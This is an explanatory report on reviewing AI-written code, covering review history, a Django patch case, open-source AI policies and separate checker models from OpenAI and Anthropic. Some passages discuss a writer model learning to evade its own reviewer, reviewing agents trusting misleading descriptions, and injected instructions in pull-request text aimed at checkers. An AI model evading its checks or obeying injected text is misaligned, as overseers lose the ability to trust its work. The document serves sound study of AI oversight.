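# Human oversight of AI-written code: should separate, simpler models check and condense it?

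## How code is reviewed, and what changes when a model writes it

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change takes effect. Review keeps mistakes out and spreads knowledge of the program among the people who maintain it. The practice developed around human authors. According to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), it kept pace with them by a happy accident, because senior engineers could read code faster than junior engineers could write it.

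Coding agents have ended that arrangement. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands to complete a software task, and it can write a thousand lines in the time a person takes to read a paragraph. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that lines of code per change at Meta more than doubled in a year. Someone or something still has to decide whether each change is right, and engineers disagree about who or what should.

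### Diffs, pull requests and tests

Programmers on a team keep their shared codebase in a repository, which records every version. To change the program, a programmer edits a separate copy and then submits a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared codebase. Reviewers read the diff, a list of the lines the change adds, removes or alters, and comment on particular lines. The author replies or revises the code, and once a reviewer approves, someone merges the change.

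Teams test code as well as reading it. A test is a small program that calls the code with chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. Many teams run their tests automatically on every pull request. A passing test is evidence mainly about the inputs its author thought of. Similarly, a diff doesn't show a line that somebody forgot to write.

*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how this routine works at Google, using interviews, a survey and the logs of about nine million changes. A developer first looks over the diff and the output of automatic analysers, then sends the change to one or more reviewers. Before the change can go in, Google's system runs style checks and the relevant tests. To proceed despite a failure, a developer has to override it explicitly.

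### From inspection meetings to a quick read

Code review began as a much heavier process. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) set out a formal procedure based on work at IBM. The team had about four people: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator, ideally from an unrelated project. They studied the material and checklists of clues to common errors, then met for no more than two hours at a time. In the meeting, one of them, usually the coder, talked through every piece of logic and every branch while the team looked for errors but did not fix them. The moderator wrote up the findings within a day and then made sure the author had resolved each one. Fagan gave the total time as 90 to 100 people-hours for systems programming, with the meeting covering about 150 lines of code an hour.

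Few organisations could keep that up. It was replaced by informal review in a web tool, which lets the author and reviewer work at different times. In the Google logs, the median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median time from start to approval was under four hours. More than 80% of changes needed at most one round of revisions. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing.

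Most programmers mention finding defects as a reason for reviewing code. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% ranked it as their first reason. They also sorted 570 real review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% suggested improvements such as clearer or tidier code. Much of the work of review therefore concerns things other than defects, though these shares don't measure how many defects the reviewers missed. The same programmers said that finding defects required a fuller understanding of the change than any other purpose of review, and interviewees named understanding as their main difficulty.

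Another purpose of review is to help developers understand each other's code, and at Google this purpose came first. An early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that others could understand. Review also meant that more than one person knew each part of the codebase.

Review also makes people accountable for changes to the code. Google normally requires approval from someone who owns the affected code, and managers at Microsoft valued review because it stopped anyone from changing the product in secret. When something breaks later, the record shows who wrote the change and who approved it.

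### What a coding agent hands over

A human author submits a diff and perhaps a paragraph of explanation, while a coding agent leaves more to review. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists the patch (the diff itself), the steps the agent took, the logs of the commands it ran and, often, a final summary. The patch may include tests that the agent wrote for its own code, and the summary tends to be worded confidently. *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews* (Bakker, 2026) finds that agent-assisted pull request descriptions are complete but so long that it takes a lot of time just to work out what the change is about.

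The agent under review produced all this material. The logs record commands that ran, but the agent chose which commands to run. The tests do pass or fail, but if the agent misread the task, the code and the test can both reflect that mistake, and the test will then pass. A summary is even weaker evidence, and it can mislead a model as well as a person. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that some reviewing agents trusted misleading descriptions and code comments.

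The *writer* is the model or agent that produced the code under review. A *checker* is a separate model, or a separate run of the same model, that judges the writer's code. A checker may run as a *subagent*, which is a model run that another agent starts for one narrow job, with its own instructions and context. It may also be a *smaller model*, which is cheaper and usually less capable than the writer. A checker can be either of these, both or neither.

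### Recall, precision and over-rejection

Judging a reviewer, human or machine, takes more than one number. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the reviewer finds. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that are real. *Over-rejection* is the share of acceptable changes that the reviewer rejects.

Suppose a team receives 100 pull requests, of which 20 contain one fault each and 80 are fine. A checker rejects 32 and names one fault in each. In 16 of these it has found the real fault, and the other 16 are fine.

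- Recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- Precision is 16 out of 32, or 50%.
- Over-rejection is 16 out of 80, or 20%.

Four faulty changes get through. If the writer improves so that only 5 of the 100 changes are faulty, and the checker's recall and over-rejection stay the same, the checker finds 4 real faults and wrongly rejects 19 good changes. Its precision falls to 4 out of 23, about 17%. Most of its alarms are now false even though the checker has got no worse, and a person who has to look into each alarm will notice how many are false. High recall alone is also easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything has a recall of 100%.

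Recall is the hardest of these to measure because it requires knowing about the faults that nobody found. Fagan called it "error detection efficiency" in 1976. For one insurance program, inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing, which exercises each part of a program separately, found another 8, and acceptance testing and six months of use found no more, so Fagan reported that inspections had caught 82% of the errors. That figure omits any error that had not surfaced after six months. Researchers today usually plant faults, take known ones from a project's history, or run tests that the reviewer never sees. Yang and colleagues also count a fault as found only if it appears among a checker's first few comments, since developers have limited attention for the rest.

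### A Django patch that looks right

Guo and colleagues' study of weaker models reviewing stronger ones includes a case in which a tidy change contained a hidden fault. The case comes from Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. Django lets programmers query a database in Python. For example, the filter `alias__isnull=True` selects the records that have no alias.

Programmers could also supply other values in place of `True` and `False`, and simple queries would appear to work. Ericson reported in *Prevent using __isnull lookup with non-boolean value* that queries across several tables could then return wrong results without any error. Finding records that have no match in another table requires an "outer join", which keeps those records. When given a value that counted as true but wasn't `True` itself, Django instead used an "inner join", which drops them. Mariusz Felisiak,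 a Django maintainer, agreed that Django should flag any non-boolean value.

A coding agent given this task added a guard with the condition `self.rhs not in (True, False)`, where `self.rhs` is the value the programmer supplied. Read as English, the condition rejects any value that is neither True nor False, which is exactly what the ticket specified. The edit is in the right place and comes with a test for the new behaviour, so a colleague with ten other pull requests waiting would probably approve it.

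The problem is how Python compares values. *PEP 285* (van Rossum, 2002) made Python's new boolean type a subtype of the integers, with True equal to 1 and False equal to 0. For a pair like this one, `in` looks for an item that is identical or equal to the value, a rule that Glenn quotes from Python's documentation in *Inaccuracy about "in" keyword for list and tuple*. The integer 1 is a different object from True but equals it, so Python counts 1 as a member of the pair, and the query runs as if the guard were not there.

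Felisiak had proposed a different condition in the ticket, `not isinstance(self.rhs, bool)`, which checks the value's type. Every boolean is an integer in Python, but an ordinary integer is not a boolean, so `isinstance(1, bool)` is false.

| Value supplied | Agent's guard | Felisiak's guard |
|---|---|---|
| `True` | accepts | accepts |
| `"false"` (a piece of text) | rejects | rejects |
| `None` | rejects | rejects |
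| `1` | accepts | rejects |
| `0` | accepts | rejects |

The agent's guard stops unusual inputs but misses the integer 1, a likely one. Felisiak wrote in the ticket that he could imagine a lot of people using 1 and 0 here, and 1 is the sort of value that leads to the wrong join.

A reader who knew both facts about Python and thought to try 1 could have found this flaw, but nothing in the diff suggests trying 1. A question in Fagan's checklists might have prompted a reader to do so: "Are All Unique Values Explicitly Tested on Input Parameters?" Running the code is a more reliable check. A single query with `alias__isnull=1` shows that the guard does not flag the value. Django's own test, in the copy that the Linux distribution Debian publishes, makes four queries, each with the integer 1. The project's official test still failed after the agent's patch.

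A test has to use the right value, though. Grebenyuk (2026), a developer whose agents write most of his code, asks them for unit tests that fail without the fix (*Bring Receipts*). This sensibly rules out tests that would pass whatever the code did. But a test that supplies the text `"false"` meets the requirement, because it fails on the old code and passes on the new code, even though the fault remains.

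### What a meaningful audit requires

A review is a meaningful audit only if the reviewer can detect a fault, explain it and stop the change.

To detect the problem in the Django case, a reviewer has to notice that 1 gets past the guard. A reviewer who sees only a plausible diff and a reassuring summary may have no realistic chance of noticing this, however carefully they read.

A checker explains a problem by giving the author or another person details to confirm, in this case the input, the line, the result, and the reason, which is that 1 equals True. "Validation may be incomplete" would also have been correct about the patch, but a checker could say that about nearly any change and sometimes be right by luck. A specific explanation also limits the damage from false alarms, because someone can run a named input and dismiss the complaint in a minute.

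Whether a reviewer can stop a change depends on how the team sets up its tools. Sadowski and colleagues note that Microsoft's review tool let authors submit changes without approval, whereas Google normally requires at least one approval. If a change can merge despite a checker's accurate comment, the comment is only advice. The old inspections were stricter, because known errors had to be fixed before the code could pass its checkpoint.

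There are three main views on who should review code that a model writes. The first is that a person must understand every change before it merges. Bakker defends a moderate form, in which the developer who submits a change must understand its effects and risks but need not know each line. The second is that separate models should check the code and a person should read a short report on the change and its suspected faults, either instead of the full diff or before it. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes a recent product that uses models to check code, Anthropic's Claude Ship, which is a set of agents that review pull requests. The third is that people can stop reading code and rely on guardrails and automation. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) discusses this arrangement as the "software factory".

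## The view that a person must understand every change

Edward Yang, who submits and reviews changes to the machine-learning library PyTorch, argues in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (2025) that review within a team should mainly bring people to agree on how the system is supposed to work. This reason for having a person understand every change doesn't depend on humans being good at finding faults, and people who hold this view don't usually claim that they are.

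Yang's example is overly defensive code. Language models often add unnecessary error handlers, or check a variable's type when the rest of the system already guarantees it. Yang could paste his objection into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it would fix the lines. He comments anyway because the author let them through. The author may not have read the lines, in which case they should, or may have a different idea of what the system guarantees, which the two of them need to settle. Afterwards, the author can have the agent fix such lines before Yang sees them.

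Better checkers don't by themselves answer Yang's argument, because a checker that flagged every needless type check would tidy the code without resolving the disagreement. He adds that models have no memory and must rediscover the system on every run, so the team has to maintain a shared understanding of it. His claim about memory has held up less well. A reader replied under the post that agents can already consult instruction and memory files. But someone still has to decide what goes in those files, and the team has to agree with it.

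In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (2026), Yang limits this advice to code that people care about understanding. For the rest, he would invest in "verifiers", meaning automated checks.

### Why reading may not bring understanding

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that AI assistance removed an automatic safeguard. Previously, a programmer who didn't understand a program would fail to change it. Now an agent can make the change and the tests can pass, without any sign of whether the person approving it understands it or only feels that they do. Spinellis cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism far better than they do. In the original study, students had to explain devices such as sewing machines and can openers.

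In Spinellis's account, the faults are also harder to see. When a person makes a slip or misreads a specification, a colleague who thinks about the problem differently will often notice. A model generates a probable continuation, so its faulty code tends to look correct. The Django guard, for example, reads almost like the ticket. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes reviewers even more likely to miss such faults.

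This argument comes from psychology, and only experiments on reviewers can show how many faults they miss. It also creates a problem for the view it supports, because if people can't tell whether they have understood a change, a rule that they must understand it is hard to follow even in good faith. Spinellis advises reviewers to be more vigilant, but vigilance does little against an illusion of understanding. Asking reviewers to explain the change is a better test of whether they understand it.

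### What open-source projects require

Several large projects ask contributors to explain their changes. LLVM, a collection of compiler software, had managed without a formal policy until nuisance contributions made with language models increased during 2025, according to LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* now lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything the tool generates before asking anyone else to. They count as the author and should be able to answer questions during review. The policy bans agents that act without human approval and tools that post review comments no person has checked, but it allows opt-in review tools that keep a human involved.

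The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* tell contributors to submit only what they understand and can defend. Under the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution's origin, and that person takes full responsibility for the contribution. The office suite LibreOffice has the strictest rule. According to Saunders (2026), in *Updated (and more restrictive) policy for LLM usage in LibreOffice development*, contributors who use a model must be able to explain every changed line in their own words.

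These rules make the contributor read the code first, which is sensible because reviewers' time is scarcer. LLVM wants every contribution to be worth more to the project than the time it takes to review, and calls those that aren't "extractive".

A contributor can also use a model to explain a change. LWN, a Linux news site, reports that the kernel developer David Hildenbrand worried about people who would pass his questions to the tool that wrote the patch. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, has met such people and calls them "Promptsplainers". LibreOffice bans model-written explanations and other messages, but maintainers can't easily enforce such a ban because they can't see whether a model wrote a message. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied pull requests that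 maintainers had marked as "AI slop", or low-value generated work, and found that only 13.9% disclosed AI use at the outset.

### From answering for code to reading it

The policies and essays share an argument that none of them sets out in full:

1. Someone must answer for the code.
2. Nobody can answer for code they don't understand.
3. Nobody can understand code they haven't read.

It follows that a person must read every change.

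Hardly anyone disputes that someone must be accountable for the code. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), written for the Godot game engine, states that AI cannot take responsibility. A company that stops reading its code is still accountable to its customers for that code.

But whether answering for code requires understanding it depends on what "answering" means. Executives apologise and pay for work they have never seen, without needing to understand it. Repairing a program or defending it in review does require understanding. Godot wants contributors who are able and willing to fix their code, so answering for code in Godot's sense requires understanding it.

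In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) considers how this view might stop holding. Once cloth came from factories, individual weavers were no longer responsible for a bad piece, and the factory replaced it. Software companies might push accountability upwards in the same way. Ronacher finds much of this unappealing and says it is unclear how it would happen.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from understanding a change to reading it. Programmers rely every day on libraries whose code they have never opened, and they know them well enough from documentation, tests and long use. Bakker's moderate version allows for this because it requires understanding a change's effects and risks, not each line. The reply is that individual lines can have effects that are easy to miss, as they did in the Django guard, but a single query was a better check there than reading. The responsible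 person needs good evidence about how the code behaves, and reading is only one source of it.

Even LLVM's policy includes, as an example of a good contribution, a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks compiler optimisations. It describes the proof as a strong signal of correctness. If a person approves a change on such evidence, the record should show that, because, as Voss points out, people who weren't there take an approval to mean that somebody understood the change.

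### When more code arrives than people can read

The obvious objection to this view is that there is too much code to read. Debian's developers voted in August 2026 to accept AI-assisted contributions as long as a person reviews and takes responsibility for them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, observes that this policy relies entirely on human review, even though reading code is one of the first things people stop doing as output rises. Those who want people to keep reading the code mostly reply that reviewers should be given less of it.

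Ronacher would limit incoming pull requests. If a team receives 50 a week and can review 40, the backlog grows by ten a week and passes 500 within a year. Older pull requests become outdated as the code around them changes, and their authors may lose interest. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when Ronacher wrote. Pi, another open-source project, automatically closes pull requests from anyone not marked as trusted.

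*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that since June 2026 the code-hosting site GitHub has let maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open. The cap stops a single prolific sender but does little when many people send a few pull requests each. The 1,786 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 people, and the median author had opened one. Chiang also warns against treating these limits as security. The malicious releases in the xz and Shai-Hulud attacks, which planted harmful code in software that other programs use, came from accounts the projects already trusted.

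A company can throttle its agents more effectively because it controls them, but it then loses some of the speed it bought them for. Ronacher accepts that loss, remarking that he was the bottleneck before there were agents.

Another remedy is to demand smaller changes. Brown (2026) argues in *More code review is bad* that review works when changes stay small, and that time saved on writing code doesn't become equally good reviewing time because reviewing is more tiring. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small contributions they can fully understand. According to the Linux news site It's FOSS, an early draft of its policy would have limited newcomers to 150 lines, not counting tests, but the project dropped the number. Such a limit would have missed most of the unwanted work. The median pull request in Raskin and colleagues' collection changed 37 lines, and 97.9% of the collection closed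 without merging.

Splitting a large change also creates problems. Suppose an agent's 1,200-line change becomes eight pull requests of 150 lines each, which leaves the reviewer with just as many lines to read. One makes a customer lookup return an empty result instead of stopping with an error, and another adds billing code that relies on that error. Each diff looks fine alone, but the combined code sends out a bill with no customer on it. A reviewer who reads one diff at a time doesn't check any of the 28 possible pairs for conflicts like this.

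Testing the whole series together would help, provided someone thinks to test the case of a missing customer. Otherwise someone has to understand the whole series, which is as big as the change the team split up, so small changes help most when they are independent of each other. A reviewer who returns to a pull request after some weeks also has to learn it again.

The last resort is to refuse outside contributions. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced settings that let a project turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators. Most projects haven't gone that far. Of 221 project policies that Chiang found listed in November 2026, 24 banned AI-generated contributions and most of the others attached conditions. Godot is stopping newcomers (people with three or fewer merged pull requests) from proposing new features without permission.

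Maintainers can reject a change quickly because, unlike merging, rejecting it requires no understanding of the code. In Raskin and colleagues' data, half of the pull requests that closed without merging were closed within about six hours. Maintainers gave no reason for 439 of them, and for 117 the only reason they gave was that the work looked AI-generated. They probably rejected some good changes too, but the data can't show how many because it includes only work that maintainers had already marked as slop.

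De Icaza's experience suggests the loss could be large. About 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, his terminal emulator library, now involve AI, and over the past year they have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. Before that, he fixed users' bugs when he had a free evening.

Projects that turn newcomers away may also run short of maintainers later. Godot's reviewers are volunteers, and part of their reward is teaching someone who might one day join them. Edward Yang would give each unknown contributor one chance at a maintainer's attention. He admits this is hard on beginners, but thinks that having a patient AI agent to answer their questions partly makes up for it.

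Refusing outside contributions also doesn't always mean less AI-written code. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two projects, Flue and tldraw, that reject outside pull requests and prefer to have their own agents do the work. Such a policy doesn't apply to a company whose own staff run the agents, because it has no outside contributors to refuse.

### If people review badly, why generate the code?

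Depierre (2026), in *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, uses the limits of human review to argue against coding agents. Developers often compare a coding model to an intern, who makes many mistakes and whose work a senior colleague should therefore check. Depierre replies that careful checking is slow. Reviewers tire after about an hour, and reviews faster than 400 lines an hour are rarely good at finding defects. Depierre guesses that most people could manage two such sessions a day, or 800 lines of code. Fagan's inspection teams went even more slowly.

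On this account, better models don't raise the limit, because someone has to read the code whether or not it contains a fault. Depierre adds that enthusiasts recommend models for the code that is hardest to review, often shell scripts, in which one wrong punctuation mark can wipe a computer.

The 800-line ceiling supports a weaker conclusion than Depierre draws from it. The median change at Google touched 24 lines, so the ceiling leaves room for 33 changes of that size. A developer who works at that scale could save time with an agent and still read everything. The ceiling mainly constrains teams that want thousands of lines a day from each person.

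Depierre's doubt about quality is more serious. If reviewers overlook the faults in model-written code, a human check is a poor reason to accept even a short change. He asks for studies of how many faults people find in such code, how fast they find them and how long they can keep it up, and says good results would change his mind.

People who want machine checkers, such as Osmani, start from the same premise, that human reading speed hasn't changed while agents produce far more to read. Depierre concludes that developers shouldn't generate the code, while Osmani has agents sort through incoming pull requests and says this has changed how he spends his time. Depierre's argument works against anyone who promises that a person will read everything, but it doesn't answer Osmani, because the essay never considers a checker. To answer him, Depierre would have to show that checkers miss the same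 faults a tired reader misses, or that people can't rely on the checkers' reports without going back to the diff.

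## The view that separate models should check the code and condense it for a person

Osmani can't carefully read every pull request that reaches his projects in a day, so a coding agent first sorts them into those that look safe to merge, those that need more work, and those that are high-risk. He spends a few minutes confirming the ones that look safe and most of his time on the risky ones, and he doesn't merge anything based only on the agent's assessment.

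In its general form, the proposal is that a checker examines every change the writer produces and sends a person a short account of it, the *condensed report*. The person then decides whether to merge. This involves four claims:

1. The checker should be a separate run from the writer.
2. The checker may be a smaller model than the writer.
3. The checker may have instructions to attack the code.
4. The checker's output should be short.

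A team can accept some of these and reject others. OpenAI's reviewer, for example, runs separately and is designed to produce sparse output, but it uses the same underlying model that writes the code.

### The reasons for each claim

The argument for having a model review its work in a fresh session is good, but the measurements are still weak. A model reviewing its work in the original session can still see the whole conversation, including the reasoning that led to a mistake. A fresh session removes that reasoning. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that review in a fresh session outperformed a second review in the original session, with no evidence that the second review improved on the first. The reviews also differed in language, so the fresh session may not explain the whole gap. A follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), compares several such arrangements on 150 errors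 planted in 30 software artefacts, but it reports that 360 of its baseline sessions left no raw model output to check.

A team can also undo the separation by accident. Course slides from UT Austin include a question about which setup gives the most independent challenge to a change. One option is a fresh reviewer that receives only the change and the current code, and can read the code but not edit it. Another gives the reviewer the writer's full transcript and asks whether it agrees, which brings back the reasoning that the fresh session was meant to remove. A third lets the reviewer make repairs without reporting them, which makes it a second writer whose work nobody has checked.

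Many companies already use coding agents to review code written by agents. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, sponsored the survey.

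A smaller model costs less to run as a checker, which matters because a team may want a review after every edit. Answering a narrow question, such as whether a new page checks the user's permissions, may also take less ability than designing the page. But benchmarks are needed to establish how many faults a small model finds.

Telling a model to attack the code is meant to counter its readiness to agree. A reviewer asked for an input that breaks a change has to produce something testable, rather than just say that the change looks right. The same problem arises when one model checks another's findings. The first version of a review pipeline built by the developer alexop confirmed all 43 findings, which alexop called "verification theater". In the next version, a stronger model tried to refute each finding separately and rejected it by default.

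The drawback of asking a model to find faults is that it will usually report some, real or not. When engineers at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, first gave a model a diff and a rough request to find bugs, they got vague suggestions, invented syntax errors and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it. The findings of such a checker therefore need to be filtered.

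The argument for a short report is that the team is trying to save the person's attention, and a ten-page report on a change only replaces one long document with another. However, a model chooses what to leave out of a short report, so the person may never learn of a fault that the model omitted.

### Why refuting a change can take less work than writing it

A code change has to work in every case that matters, so one failing case is enough to show that it is wrong. The agent that wrote the Django guard had to interpret the ticket, find the right place in the code, choose a condition and write a test, but a single query with the integer 1 showed that the guard was wrong.

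Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) make this argument for OpenAI's reviewer in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. They say that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few targeted guesses and checks.

The advantage exists only when there is a fault to find. If the change is correct, no single query can prove it, and the checker eventually stops because it runs out of budget or checks to try. A clean report then means only that those checks found nothing, so its value depends on which checks were run. The checker also needs a correct description of what the code should do. If the ticket describes the wrong behavior, the checker may pass code that matches it.

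Trębacz and colleagues tested how little computation a checker needs. They had GPT-5.1-Codex review code containing faults that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed, and varied the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) it could use. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the checker still caught a large share of the serious faults. More tokens mostly reduced false alarms and made the checker's confidence more accurate. As the number of tokens shrank, performance fell faster on model-written code, where checks that use little computation are most needed, than on human-written code.

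The test probably makes checking with little compute look better than it is. It included only faults that an earlier model had already found, so it left out the faults that models tend to miss. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the test can't show whether any new findings are correct. They also varied how much reasoning one model could do while keeping its size fixed. The result therefore supports a brief check by a capable model, but it doesn't show whether a smaller model would do as well.

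### From the diff to the condensed report

Most published systems work in roughly the same order. Suppose a team had used one on the Django patch.

The pipeline first gathers the diff, the ticket, the surrounding code and the commands that run the tests, and discards files the checker doesn't need to read. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a filter that drops most automatically generated files but keeps database migrations, because tools often label these as generated even though they change how a program stores its data. The code author's description of the change could also contain instructions aimed at the checker, so Cloudflare removes the tags that would let such text pass for part of the checker's own instructions.

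A coordinating agent then sends narrow questions to subagents. For the Django patch, it might ask one subagent which non-boolean values get past the new condition and ask another what existing code would start to fail. The Anthropic *Code Review* plugin, an add-on for Claude Code, uses five reviewers. One looks for bugs and another checks the change against the project's written guidance. The other three use the file's history, comments on earlier pull requests and the comments in the code. Cloudflare also tells each subagent what to ignore. Its security reviewer, for instance, must not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions.

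The subagents' findings are still only suspicions, so another agent tests each one. For the Django patch, it would run a query with `alias__isnull=1` and see that no error appears. If the agent can't run the code, it can trace what the code would do. The documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review* service suggests requiring a file and line number for every claim about behaviour, because a model may otherwise guess what a function does from its name.

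The coordinator next discards duplicates, since two subagents may describe the same fault in different words. This step can lose information if two separate faults affect the same line. The coordinator then ranks the remaining faults. Anthropic's service marks a bug as "Important" if someone should fix it before merging, "Nit" if it is minor, and "Pre-existing" if it was in the codebase before the pull request.

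For the Django patch, the condensed report could be three sentences long: "The new condition accepts 1 and 0 because Python treats them as equal to True and False. A query with `alias__isnull=1` runs without an error. Checking the value's type would fix this." If the pipeline leaves out minor points, the report should give their number. Anthropic's documentation suggests posting at most five nits and counting the rest.

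The report then goes to a person, who can run the query, send the change back or overrule the checker. When the writer submits a new version, the pipeline runs again, and it needs a rule for when to stop. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request at Anthropic that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. One remedy in Anthropic's documentation is to report only important faults after the first round.

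### OpenAI's reviewer

OpenAI trained its reviewer as part of Codex, its coding agent. In October 2025 the reviewer handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and OpenAI also runs it on all of its own pull requests. OpenAI sells Codex, and the account by Trębacz and colleagues ends with instructions for turning the reviewer on.

In OpenAI's work, the writer and the checker are the same underlying model with different tasks, so the results are evidence about a separate run with its own instructions and training. They don't show what a smaller model, or one from another company, would find.

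Most earlier automated reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a few surrounding lines, which is fast but doesn't show how the change affects the rest of the program. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. With this access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further. They could draw on earlier work, including CriticGPT, OpenAI's 2024 model for criticising code, but considered it unsuitable for everyday use.

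Human evaluators judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. In a talk with the same title as the written account, Trębacz (2025) says that even very experienced engineers struggled to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. She had trouble with her own code too, and once spent an hour on a comment she thought was wrong before finding it was right. Evaluators in a hurry could easily have counted some correct comments as false alarms.

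OpenAI gave up some recall for higher precision because it believed developers ignore or switch off a tool that raises too many false alarms. For the same reason, the model that grades code during training makes a poor reviewer afterwards. The grader scores the writing model's attempts, and the writing model learns from those scores. The grader can be oversensitive because no person has to investigate each alarm. It may also have extra information about the task, so it can enforce the instructions exactly without guessing what anyone intended.

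A deployed reviewer has to work from vague requests and unwritten conventions, and each mistake wastes a developer's time. If it assumes too much about what the author meant, it will flag code that does what the author wanted. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a code-writing model trained too hard to score well with its grader may produce overly cautious or stylised code. The needless error handlers that Edward Yang objects to in PyTorch would fit that description, though nobody has shown that such training caused them.

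The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes entirely by itself in the cloud. Of those comments, 46% lead the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. If the reviewer left at most one comment per pull request, about 166 of every 1,000 such Codex pull requests would change in response.

These percentages measure what authors do, not precision. An author may ignore a correct comment, or accept a wrong one because changing the code is easier than arguing. Authors often use Codex to make the change, which makes accepting a comment even easier.

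Trębacz and colleagues also use the comparison to look for a more serious problem, that the model might learn to write code that gets past its own checks. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code. But if the writer and reviewer share a blind spot, the reviewer won't comment on the resulting fault, so the fault can't affect the share of comments that authors act on. The figures of 46% and 53% therefore don't measure how many such faults the reviewer misses.

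Another encouraging sign OpenAI reports is that fewer merged pull requests later need bug fixes. But the company warns that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee, and Trębacz says in her talk that people had already begun to do so.

### When a finding is worth showing

Trębacz and colleagues express the preference for precision as a formula. A finding is worth showing if this value is above zero:

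P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. The cost saved is the harm the fault would have caused later. The cost of checking applies whether or not the finding is right. A false alarm does further harm, such as an unnecessary edit or some lost trust in the tool.

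Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of being right and would save an hour of repairs if it is. Checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15 minutes. The finding's value is 0.8 × 60 − 10 − 0.2 × 15, or 35 minutes. A remark with a 30% chance of being right that would save only 10 minutes has a value of 0.3 × 10 − 10 − 0.7 × 15, or −17.5 minutes, so the checker should leave it out.

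| Finding | Chance it is right | Minutes saved if right | Minutes to check | Extra minutes lost if wrong | Value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bug | 80% | 60 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| Doubtful minor remark | 30% | 10 | 10 | 15 | −17.5 |
| Likely bug, with an input to run | 80% | 60 | 1 | 15 | 44 |
| Likely bug that takes an hour to check | 80% | 60 | 60 | 15 | −15 |
| Unlikely but very costly failure | 10% | 600 | 10 | 15 | 36.5 |

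Including an input to run makes a report of the likely bug worth nine minutes more, though the finding is no more likely to be right. A long check makes a comment worth less. One comment took Trębacz an hour to check, and a comment like that can waste time even when it is correct, unless the fault would have taken up more than an hour.

The last row shows a limit to preferring precision. The warning is false nine times out of ten, but it is worth slightly more than the one about the likely bug in the first row because the failure would take up ten hours. A checker with one confidence threshold for everything would hide this warning. Teams should therefore accept more false alarms about payments or passwords than about the wording of an error message, and OpenAI lets them adjust the balance with written instructions for each project.

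The formula needs an accurate probability for each finding. If the checker assigns an 80% probability to findings that are right half the time, the first row is worth 12.5 minutes instead of 35. The formula also treats each finding separately, but a developer who has just dismissed nineteen false alarms is unlikely to spend a full ten minutes on the next finding.

### Anthropic's team of agents

Anthropic launched a managed code review service in March 2026 and charges by usage. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents look for bugs in parallel, test the findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest. The developer gets an overview comment and comments on specific lines. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. Teams that choose a review after every push pay for each one.

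After Anthropic began using the service on its own code, the share of its pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The service found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. It also flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

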